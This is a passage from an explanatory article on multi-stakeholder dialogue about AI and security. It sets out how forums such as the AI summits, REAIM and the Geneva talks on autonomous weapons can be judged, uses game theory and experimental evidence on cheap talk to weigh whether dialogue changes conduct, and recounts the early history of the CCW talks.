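# Multi-stakeholder dialogue on AI risk: the case for it and its record in security forums

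## What multi-stakeholder dialogue is and how its effects can be judged

Multi-stakeholder dialogue is repeated, organised discussion in which governments take part alongside companies, researchers, civil society groups or other non-state bodies. Several standing forums and series of summits now hold such discussions on artificial intelligence (AI) and security. They cover subjects ranging from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, to the misuse of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Supporters see continuing, inclusive dialogue as one of the main tools against these dangers. Critics reply that governments and companies use it to avoid making commitments. Deciding between these views requires a clear definition of dialogue and a way to distinguish a forum's effects from what would have happened without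 it.

*Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) defines multi-stakeholder governance as two or more classes of actors jointly governing something they regard as public. Under this definition, authority has more than one centre, and procedural rules determine who holds which part of it. The four classes are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society. Dialogue requires less, since participants can meet for years without governing anything together.

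Four related activities are also often called multi-stakeholder dialogue. In multilateral negotiation, only governments decide, even if others take part. Companies and civil society groups, for instance, joined the early work on the Council of Europe's AI convention, but states held the most sensitive stage behind closed doors at the request of the United States, as Natorski (2025) recounts in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In public consultation, respondents send their views to a government and seldom meet each other. Industry self-regulation involves only firms, as in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Expert advisers are chosen for their knowledge and provide findings for others to use. These categories can overlap. Before the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, adopted its AI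 recommendation, an informal group of experts from government, industry, trade unions and universities drafted an input document, which intergovernmental bodies then reworked.

### Who may attend, speak, draft and decide

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) split these rights between different groups. More than 2,000 delegates attended events at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and people from industry, universities and civil society spoke in its debates. However, a diplomat told Natorski that the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the collective text before the summit opened, and only states could endorse it.

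So "inclusive" means little unless one specifies which of the four rights it covers. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, objected to the yes-or-no label "multi-stakeholder" because it is so crude that organisers of rather closed processes can claim it. Scholte (2020), in another work called *Multistakeholderism*, distinguishes more usefully between "ancillary" arrangements, in which an intergovernmental body brings outsiders into its work but states still decide, and "executive" ones, in which the mixed body itself makes and administers the rules. The forums on AI and security that produce agreed texts between states are all ancillary.

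### Where the model came from

Cooperation across sectors on global problems goes back to the nineteenth century, though Scholte dates most of its growth to the period since the late 1990s. The best-known case is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that oversees the internet's domain name system. According to the Internet Governance Project's *The power to govern ourselves* (2024), nobody used the word "multistakeholder" when ICANN was founded, while "privatization" came up often. The Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce had rejected top-down government regulation in favour of private contracts.

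Governments later asserted their own authority in the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). It recommended a multi-stakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels", but also declared policy authority over public questions about the internet to be "the sovereign right of States". It reconciled the two with the phrase "in their respective roles", which let each side interpret its own role broadly, and the same ambiguity persists in AI diplomacy.

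The other origin of multi-stakeholder dialogue is work on corporate responsibility, in which business, civil society and governments drew up joint codes of conduct for global companies on corruption, labour conditions, human rights and the environment. Some of this work dealt with security well before AI became a security issue. The Kimberley Process aims to curb the trade in conflict diamonds, and an international code covers private security firms. Taggart and Abraham, in *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, describe the model as a norm that everyone who affects a public problem, or is affected by it, should help address it, but they find that the norm has spread only to a limited extent. Natorski reads China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as treating countries as the only actors in international cooperation on AI.

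AI security took up the multi-stakeholder model mainly because companies and states hold different knowledge and powers. Private companies build the frontier models and have much of the knowledge of how they behave. In September 2023 the British Technology Secretary, wanting to know how the leading developers handled dangerous capabilities, asked them to publish their safety policies, and six firms did so. States command armed forces, make law and sign treaties, and no company can bind an army. Speed is another argument for the model. Scholte observes that the internet grew faster than old-style diplomacy could match, and AI has hardly been slower. Internet governance and AI security are also directly linked. At the Internet Governance Forum in 2025, a UN-sponsored meeting with a mixed membership, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and its partners proposed a session on AI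 in defence, arguing that debate about security lagged behind debate about civilian uses.

### Five steps from attendance to conduct

A forum can succeed in some ways and fail in others, so it helps to grade its effects on a five-step scale, with a different kind of evidence for each step.

1. Attendance. The parties that matter come, and come back. Participant lists are enough here, provided that they also reveal who stayed away.
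2. Shared understanding. Participants come to describe a risk, or define a term, in the same way. Good evidence would be rival governments using a common definition in later papers of their own, where they had used different ones before. A chair's praise for a rich discussion is not evidence.
3. Agreed text. Participants endorse an outcome document, usually one without legal force. The text and the list of endorsers prove this step, but one should still look for a commitment in it: an undertaking specific enough for an outsider to tell whether anyone kept it.
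4. Adopted policy. A state or company writes the matter into its own rules, such as a law, a military directive or a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that the AI testing organisation METR keeps, collects company documents of this kind alongside the pledge to publish them.
5. Changed conduct. A developer holds back a model, or an army stops using a system, that it would otherwise have released or used. Evidence has to come from actions, and preferably from someone other than the actor.

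Researchers on environmental agreements draw similar distinctions. In *Disaggregating International Regimes*, Stokke separates what the parties to the Barents Sea fisheries regime knew, what they regulated and how they behaved, and considers what each would have been without the regime. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness* compares the ozone and climate agreements using the terms "output", "outcome" and "impact", where impact refers to the state of the problem itself. Impact mostly can't be measured in AI security, because nobody can count the attacks that did not take place, so the scale stops at conduct.

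The steps also do not have to come in order. Governments sometimes agree on wording because each understands it differently, and a company can adopt a policy without an agreed text.

### What would have happened anyway

The hard part of judging a dialogue's effects is establishing cause. On 18 December 2023, less than seven weeks after the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. The 27-page document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), scores each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, and bars the release of any model that still scores above medium after them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted the framework as progress on commitments made at Bletchley and at the following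 summit in Seoul. On the scale this looks like an adopted policy, and the summits seem to deserve the credit.

The dates give less support to the idea that the summits prompted OpenAI's framework. The Seoul summit took place five months after the framework appeared. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a contribution to the Bletchley summit, had already announced a new team and a risk policy that the team would develop. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates the companion paper to 26 October, before the Bletchley summit opened, and mentions a Preparedness Framework in development.

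That does not prove the summit was irrelevant either. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, issued on 27 October 2023, records that the firms published their policies at the minister's request, and that several were already putting the central idea into practice by deciding in advance at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or stop. People prepare for meetings, so a meeting can have effects before it takes place. The dates are consistent with OpenAI having written its framework for its own reasons, but also with Bletchley having hastened it or changed its contents.

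Google DeepMind's case is similar. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company released its Frontier Safety Framework in the week before the Seoul summit of May 2024. In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, Lue (2024) wrote on the company's behalf that it had done so to contribute to the discussions there. In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic who found the document thin hoped that DeepMind had merely been rushing to release something in time. If that guess is right, the summit changed the release date and perhaps did not improve the contents.

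*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that high compliance with a shallow agreement is weak evidence of cooperation. An agreement's "depth" is the distance between what it requires and what its members would have done without it. Scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, and some concluded that enforcement hardly matters. The paper compares this reasoning to that of a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, counts the wrong notes, finds no more than in a rival district and declares rehearsals useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces, and states likewise choose which treaties to sign.

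In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal defend a formula that scores a regime's effectiveness from three quantities: actual performance (AP), performance with no regime (NR) and the best collective result possible (CO).

Effectiveness = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

In a hypothetical case, seven of ten AI developers publish safety policies after a summit. If four would have published anyway, the summit's score is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4), or one half. If six would have, the score is one quarter. Seven policies are published in both cases, but the score differs because it depends on how many developers would have published without the summit, which nobody can observe.

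The political scientist Oran Young objected that such estimates are fragile, that the "best result" is open to dispute, and that a focus on visible behaviour leaves out learning. Hovi and colleagues concede part of this, but note that the objection about learning seems to apply only where learning never alters behaviour. For AI forums, a numerical score would suggest more precision than is possible. Some evidence can still narrow down what effect a forum had: dated drafts, phrases from its text that reappear in a later policy, the conduct of similar firms or states that stayed away, and the trend before the meeting. Young's point about learning is also a fair reason to treat shared understanding as a separate step, but not to count it as changed conduct.

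### Three traps in the evidence

Much of the evidence on compliance comes from the parties themselves, and outsiders can check only some of it. In its 2025 update, OpenAI reported that the American and British AI safety institutes had evaluated its o1 models, which those institutes can confirm or deny. It also reported "significant investments" in protecting its research infrastructure, a claim that readers outside the company cannot assess.

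Promises to do what the signatory already does are harder to spot, because the signatory keeps them. On the day of the Seoul summit, OpenAI welcomed the new company commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". Much of the pledge was therefore shallow for OpenAI, in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors. It may have been deeper for a firm with no safety framework. Even a redundant promise also makes a later retreat easier to see.

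Military secrecy makes the effects of dialogue harder to judge. From the ground, a drone whose target was chosen by software can look the same as one whose target was chosen by a remote operator. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a particular attack. An army could therefore keep or break a pledge on human control without outsiders knowing. For armed forces, a published directive is often the best evidence available, and a lack of information about their conduct is not evidence for or against a forum's effectiveness.

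### The forums

A forum's decision rule affects what it can produce. Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any one state objects. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work this way, and in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) a campaigner accused some states of "weaponizing" the rule to block progress. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that participants at the November 2026 review conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations refused "negotiate". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the new two-year mandate leaves the legal nature of the result open.

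Elsewhere, each participant chooses whether to sign. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May 2024, and more companies had joined by February 2025. Members of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics do not sign anything. UNIDIR's *RAISE* explains that participation implies no position on security questions, and some members prefer to stay off the public list. Talks between rival powers are called Track 1 when they are between officials, Track 2 when they are among private experts, and Track 1.5 when they include both.

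| Forum | Dates | Convener | Participants | Decision rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Since 2014; new mandate November 2026 | States parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | States; UN bodies, the Red Cross and campaigners also attend | Consensus of states | No new rules yet; binding protocol possible |
| REAIM summits | Since 2023 | Host governments | States, companies, researchers, civil society | Each state chooses whether to endorse | None |
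| UN work on military AI | Since 2024 | General Assembly, on a Dutch and South Korean initiative | Member states; others may offer views | Vote of states | Recommendations only |
| Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) | Since March 2024 | UNIDIR with Microsoft | Individuals from government, industry, research and civil society | No decisions that bind members | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created 2025 | General Assembly | Governments and other stakeholders | Discussion only | None |
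| AI summits | Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Host governments | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Each government chooses whether to endorse | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024; signatories added to February 2025 | British and South Korean governments | AI companies | Each company chooses whether to sign | Voluntary |
| Talks between rival powers | Various | Governments or private institutes | Officials (Track 1), private experts (Track 2) or both (Track 1.5) | Agreement of all sides | Usually none |

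## Why dialogue might reduce AI risk, and why it might not

Almost none of these forums can impose obligations. Hardly anyone disputes that governments have to talk before they can agree on binding rules, but people disagree about whether continuing dialogue reduces the dangers of AI even if no binding rules follow.

### The case for continuing dialogue

UN officials made this claim in July 2026, when the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva. According to IT-Online, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the meeting gave every country a seat at the table for the first time, and that participation now had to lead to action. The UN complained that countries with advanced AI industries had shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences had the least say. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the two chairs, attributed the meeting's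 credibility to the openness of its preparation.

In the military field, UNIDIR gave similar reasons for a 2025 conference on AI, security and ethics that brought together nearly 500 people. It argued that policymakers increasingly want shared cross-border understandings, norms and standards, so states need a place to meet companies, researchers and civil society. Summit hosts have reasoned similarly, and in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 the British government and its guests resolved to sustain an inclusive global dialogue on AI.

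The strongest argument for dialogue is roughly as follows. A model built in one country can do damage in another, so no government can contain the risk alone. Companies and states each know things the other doesn't, and people in countries without an AI industry know which harms reach them. Any agreement will soon need revision, so the parties have to keep meeting. States also have less reason to follow or help enforce rules they had no part in writing. If all this is right, dialogue is a large part of governing AI.

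Even if all of this is right, the participants might still behave exactly as they did before, depending on what the dialogue changes.

### What talking could change

The simplest benefit of dialogue is that participants can share information. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A diplomat who wants a safety agreement can learn from this what to offer in exchange. But participants choose what to disclose. A company is unlikely to describe an unfixed weakness in its model in front of its competitors, and listeners have reason to discount any statement that benefits the speaker.

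Dialogue can reveal when states use the same term to mean different things. Suppose two states promise to keep weapons under "human control". One means that a person approves each strike, and the other means that a person wrote the mission plan. Both could keep the promise as they understand it and still accuse each other of breaking it. Talks that expose the difference beforehand can prevent this dispute, even if they do not resolve the difference. UNIDIR's security programme helps by documenting where views on military AI converge and diverge.

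Dialogue can also change what each side expects of the other, even if their interests stay the same. A company may be willing to delay a risky release if its rivals delay theirs, and a public promise from them gives it some reason to expect that they will.

Persuasion does change a participant's interests, or at least what the participant takes them to be. A general who learns that a targeting system fails in fog may stop wanting it. Socialisation is slower. Officials and executives who meet year after year learn what respectable states and companies do, and begin to mind falling short of it. But both processes act on delegates, who may return with changed views to a ministry or board that took no part in the dialogue. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, makes a related point in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars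 Journal, 2026). She argues that countries cannot signal credibly how they will and will not use military AI unless the people who are responsible for the policy and use the systems attend alongside diplomats and lawyers.

Some effects of dialogue may appear only years later, through personal contacts. Specialists get to know their counterparts abroad at meetings and can reach them later in a crisis, or when a government changes its position. The usual example is Pugwash, the conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Such contacts are useful only to the extent that the specialists have access to decision-makers.

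Another reason for inclusion is legitimacy, since people tend to accept a rule more readily if they had a say in it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities manage shared resources, studied what long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems had in common. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) lists several shared features, including rules that most of the people affected can help make and change, monitoring, and penalties that start low and rise with repeated breaches. AI forums have copied the participation but mostly left out the other features. Inclusion can also reduce candour, since an army will say less in front of 500 people than in front of five.

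Small Wars Journal describes one case in which security talks led to government action. Participants at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual gathering of defence officials in Singapore, began discussing the vulnerability of undersea infrastructure in 2025. A year later, countries launched an initiative to draw up guiding principles for protecting it. On the five-step scale, this is progress towards an agreed text, but it does not show whether anyone protects undersea cables differently as a result.

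### Two games between developers

Game theory explains more exactly how expectations matter, and when they don't. In a simple example, two AI developers each choose either to race or to show restraint, such as by holding back a model until testing is finished. The table gives illustrative numbers for what one developer receives in two versions of this situation.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Own payoff in Game A | Own payoff in Game B |
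|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 4 | 3 |
| Restrain | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |

In Game A, which game theorists call a stag hunt, joint restraint is the best result for both. It is still risky, because a developer that restrains alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the other developer restrains. The expected payoffs are:

Restrain: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

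Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint has the higher expected payoff when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above 2/3. A developer that puts p at 0.5 expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If a meeting raises its estimate to 0.8, the figures become 3.2 and 2.8, and the developer chooses restraint without any money, law or threat.

Game B is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing ahead alone now brings the largest prize.

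Restrain: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Race: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1

In Game B, racing is better by exactly 1 whatever the value of p. Even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that bind nobody and don't reduce the sender's payoff, should not change this outcome.

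Talk may be worthless even in Game A. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in such games each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself. A developer that intends to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if the rival races too, so it gains by promising restraint. An honest developer would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it and p should not change. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that the economists Farrell and Rabin accepted this logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Farrell thought the order of events might matter. He found Aumann's argument compelling if players choose their move before they speak, but much less clear if they speak first.

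One of two ways to make restraint worthwhile in Game B is to penalize racing. If others catch a racing developer with probability q and then impose a loss of f, restraint is the better choice when q × f is greater than 1. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is the most the racer could win.

The other is repetition. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability d, and that both developers restrain until one of them races, after which both race for good. Steady restraint is then worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Racing at once brings 4 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good whenever d is 1/3 or more, provided that the other developer is following the same plan. As in Game A, the decision depends on what each developer expects of the other, so talk can make a difference. This is probably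 the best theoretical argument for continuing dialogue. It depends on each side being able to see what the other did, and on no single round deciding the contest. Repetition offers little if the first developer of a sufficiently powerful system would be out of reach of retaliation.

AI security probably includes situations of both kinds. Two nuclear powers would both suffer if software misclassified a radar echo as an attack, and neither gains much by taking humans out of the launch decision while the other keeps them in, so their situation resembles Game A. A company that postpones a profitable model while its rival releases one loses customers, which is closer to Game B. Much of the disagreement about dialogue is about which game the participants are playing.

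### What happens when experimenters let people talk

One of the three coordination games Charness tested was Game A with its payoffs multiplied by ten and then increased by fifty, so the threshold is again 2/3. Students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona played ten rounds, each against a randomly chosen partner. In each pair, one student marked an intended move on a slip of paper, and then both chose their moves. The pairs reached the best joint outcome in 84% of rounds, against 21% when nobody could send a message. Under Aumann's argument, the messages should have made no difference.

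In another treatment, Charness made the senders fix their move before writing the message. The results were then much closer to those without messages, as Farrell had suggested. If that carries over to AI, a summit pledge is worth more from a company that has not yet decided on a release than from one that has already scheduled it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the messages had very little effect. Senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative.

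Aumann's objection also has experimental support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), Clark, Kay and Sefton had 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester play one of two games with slightly different payoffs. In one game, the cautious move paid the same whatever the other player did, so a cautious player had no reason to mislead anyone. Letting both players announce their intentions raised the share of cases with the best joint outcome from 2% to 70%. In the other game, a cautious player gained if the partner took the risk, just as a racer does in Game A. Announcements in that game raised the share only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Even after both players had announced the cooperative move, they made it less than half the time.

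It is unclear why talk worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. One of Charness's games required the same confidence in the partner as the second Manchester game (7/8), so the risk of cooperating cannot be the whole explanation. The number of senders or the medium might matter, since in Barcelona one player sent a handwritten message, whereas in Manchester both players typed theirs at the same time.

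Face-to-face conversation greatly increases cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. For *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) had 334 people in Amsterdam play the game once. Defecting paid 4 more than cooperating, whatever the partner did. Among people who chose before meeting their partner, 21% cooperated. Ten seconds of looking at each other in silence barely raised the rate. Two minutes of conversation without promises raised it to 43%, and two minutes of unrestricted conversation raised it to 77%. He and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the total effect to participants judging whether their partner was cooperative, and the rest to promises, which people did not want to break even though defecting paid more.

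Other research also finds that communication increases cooperation. A paper by He and colleagues, citing two reviews, puts the average effect of meeting and talking at 40 percentage points. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and concluded that a model of pure self-interest did worst at explaining the role of language. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes and found d = 1.01, meaning that average cooperation was about one standard deviation higher with communication than without it. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

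Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this in experiments where groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that yielded less when overused. Some groups could talk to reach an agreement, some could pay a fee to fine another player, and some could do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) gives the results, including those of a follow-up in which groups could design their own fines. The table shows results from the harder version, in which each player had 25 tokens and cheating was more tempting.

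| Condition | Share of the maximum return | Rate of broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | −3% | No agreements |
| Discussion before each round | 62% | 13% |
| Fines only | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the gain | No agreements |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% (69% after fees and fines) | Not given |
| Group agreed on a strategy and its own fines | 93% | 4% |
| Group could do so but declined | 56% | 42% |

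In the easier version, where each player had ten tokens, discussion alone brought groups close to 100% of the maximum. Players broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions. They could see the group's total but not who had taken too much, so they scolded the unknown culprit, who tended to go back to keeping the agreement.

The last two rows of the table need some caution, because the 93% comes from four groups and the 56% from only two, and the groups that declined may have been less cooperative to begin with. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, a later experiment in a setting meant to be more realistic, found that the power to punish did not increase cooperation, with or without discussion, while non-binding agreements did significantly better. In both sets of results, punishment without talk achieved little, but they conflict on whether punishment adds anything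 once people can talk.

### From students to governments and companies

The conditions in the Barcelona, Manchester and Amsterdam experiments do not hold for AI. Participants earned roughly the price of a meal, knew the payoffs in advance, all held the same position and learned the results promptly. In AI the stakes are much higher, developers and governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, some are far ahead of others, and others cannot see most of what they do with their models.

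The students also spoke for themselves, whereas a summit delegate speaks for an organisation that can overrule or replace them. This weakens the largest effect that He and colleagues found, which came from judging the other person's character. A minister's honesty is poor evidence of what the next minister will do, let alone what the army will do. The remaining effect, reluctance to break a promise, may hold up better if an organisation has customers, staff or allies who would object if the organisation broke its word.

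Some evidence comes from outside the university. Ostrom reports that more than 200 forest users in rural Colombia behaved much as students had in a similar experiment. In another Colombian study, people in five villages who could talk face to face took less from the forest than people in five others who faced an official limit with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. In Nepal, irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves did better than government-run ones on physical condition, water supply and crop yields. Those farmers met regularly, but they also appointed monitors and punished rule-breaking, and they could see one another's fields.

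Governments have one advantage over students in that they expect to deal with each other for decades. The experiments give good reason to reject the view that cheap talk never matters, but they don't measure how much it matters between states or firms.

### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that talk replaces commitments. A minister who has hosted a summit can present it as an achievement, and then faces less pressure to do anything more demanding. Ong notes that the UN's exchanges on military AI in June 2026 had to produce only a factual summary for the Secretary-General. Defenders can answer that talk replaced nothing where no binding agreement was within reach. Talk can also lead to commitments, as when four of Ostrom's six groups used their discussion to set fines on themselves. But this can happen only if commitments are on the agenda, and in many AI forums they are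 not.

Consensus raises a different problem, because if every participant has a veto, the least willing one limits what the forum can agree. Organisers may propose less even without a formal veto. Ong describes how, before the vote on the UN exchanges, supporters stressed to the major powers that the plan was reasonable and modest. Russia and the United States voted against it anyway. The best defence of consensus is that an ambitious text means little if the states that build the systems reject it. A weak text can also be strengthened later. The ozone convention of 1985 set no limits on production, but governments added them two years later in the Montreal Protocol. A forum with a weak text can claim this precedent only if its later texts get stronger.

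Talks can also help those who gain from delay. Critics have said this of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, since a state that leads in these weapons loses nothing from another year of discussion. But when a forum stalls, governments can still legislate at home or negotiate elsewhere, as they did over anti-personnel mines in 1997. The criticism is therefore convincing only if someone put off an alternative because of the talks. Evidence of this is hard to find because plans that governments never pursued leave few records.

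Companies and funders that convene a dialogue may shape what it discusses. UNIDIR runs its roundtable in partnership with Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the rules for military AI. The partnership does not prove that Microsoft steers the agenda, and the field of business and human rights offers better evidence on the general problem. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), based on a decade of research, covers forty multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies. Each had a mixed governing body and some way to check compliance, such as monitoring, reporting or a complaints procedure. MSI Integrity concluded that this "grand experiment" had failed and that the initiatives were not effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy.

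This is discouraging for AI forums, most of which have no way of checking compliance. But weak enforcement could have produced the same failure even if no company had steered anything, so the failure is not clear proof of capture. Supporters of dialogue can also cite another part of the verdict, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, that such initiatives can be "important and necessary venues for learning, dialogue, and trust-building". Excluding the companies would remove most of the knowledge about frontier models from the discussion. The objection is strongest against anyone who relies on such a forum for protection. It is also a good reason for forums to publish who funds them and who sets the agenda.

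Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance may only show how little the parties promised. They were responding to Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty obligations. Chayes and Chayes thought states usually fall short because of vague wording, a lack of capacity or the time that change takes, and seldom because they cheat deliberately. They therefore saw little use for punishment and preferred to clarify the rules, help states that could not meet them and keep talking. Downs and his co-authors countered that the deeper an agreement goes, the more a state can gain by cheating, so deep agreements need stronger enforcement. Roughly speaking, Chayes and Chayes expected a world of Game A, while Downs and his co-authors warned that serious cooperation looks more like Game B.

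For some AI commitments, Chayes and Chayes have the stronger argument. A small state that endorses a declaration on military AI may lack the engineers and lawyers to review a weapon, and a penalty would not provide them. Their argument fits a leading AI company less well, because such a company has the staff to keep a pledge to delay a dangerous model but also a strong motive to break it. The company's rate of compliance matters less than what it does when compliance conflicts with its interests.

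### What would count for each side

Both sides expect well-attended meetings, satisfied participants and calls for more meetings, so these outcomes are not evidence for either. More than 500 of the submissions to the UN asked for its Dialogue to continue after July 2026, according to IT-Online. That shows demand for the forum, but not an effect on risk.

Evidence that a particular mechanism had worked would strengthen the case for dialogue. For example, a government might adopt in its military directives a definition that first appeared in a forum's draft. A company might hold back a model because its competitors had promised to do the same, while similar companies outside the forum released theirs. After one participant broke a commitment, others might protest and the offender might start complying again, as players did in Ostrom's laboratory experiments. Outcome documents that became more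 specific from one meeting to the next would be weaker evidence.

The critics' case would be stronger if a forum's documents were as vague at the fourth meeting as at the first, if its members behaved no differently from non-members with similar interests, or if the states with most to gain from delay were the keenest on further talks and the most opposed to a deadline. The most important evidence is what signatories do when keeping a pledge would mean losing money or military advantage. If a signatory then drops the pledge and no other member of the forum objects, the pledge was probably empty from the start.

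## Autonomous weapons: the Geneva talks since 2014

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. This is the longest-running dialogue on AI and security, so if patient discussion eventually leads to rules, it should do so here first. Governments have agreed on a description of the weapons and a list of precautions, but they have not yet agreed to ban any kind of autonomous weapon. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

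### The convention and its observers

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980 as a framework for protocols that ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the laser protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents.

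The parties have adopted no new protocol since 2003, as Løvold noted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder has criticised the slow pace of the talks, so his emphasis should be treated with some caution. But he links much of his reporting to recordings and transcripts of the meetings.

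Only the parties to the CCW make decisions, and they do so by consensus. They cannot settle disputes by majority vote, as many UN bodies can on procedure and sometimes on substance, so one state can block an agenda as easily as a treaty. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quoted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), argues that consensus began as a goal and gradually became a condition for any action. One advantage of the rule is that it has kept the main military powers in the talks. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council are parties.

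Everyone else attends as an observer, a category that includes states outside the convention, international organisations and civil society groups (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The European Union and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, are observers. Researchers have no category of their own, so they come with a delegation, an institute or a campaign.

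Observers can speak in open sessions and submit papers, and some of their contributions are very detailed. At the expert group's final session of 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of several hundred campaign groups, made separate statements on the paragraphs defining the weapons and those on human control. But observers have no part in the decision, and they miss many of the informal consultations. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, welcomed an online meeting in May 2025 because parties and observers attended it together. They had met separately at earlier consultations under the same mandate and were due to do so again for the next three.

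### From informal meetings to agreed elements

The first meetings, from 2014, were informal exchanges of views. At the convention's Fifth Review Conference in 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), open to all of them. When the group began work in 2017, the parties had agreed on little beyond the name of its subject. They have renewed the group ever since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

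In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, the law of armed conflict applies in full to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Few governments had ever disputed this. The principles left open the main point in dispute, how much control a person must keep over a weapon after activating it. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), reported on one of the group's meetings in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. It blamed the two countries for a minimal outcome. Both had objected to listing human control as a critical issue for discussion.

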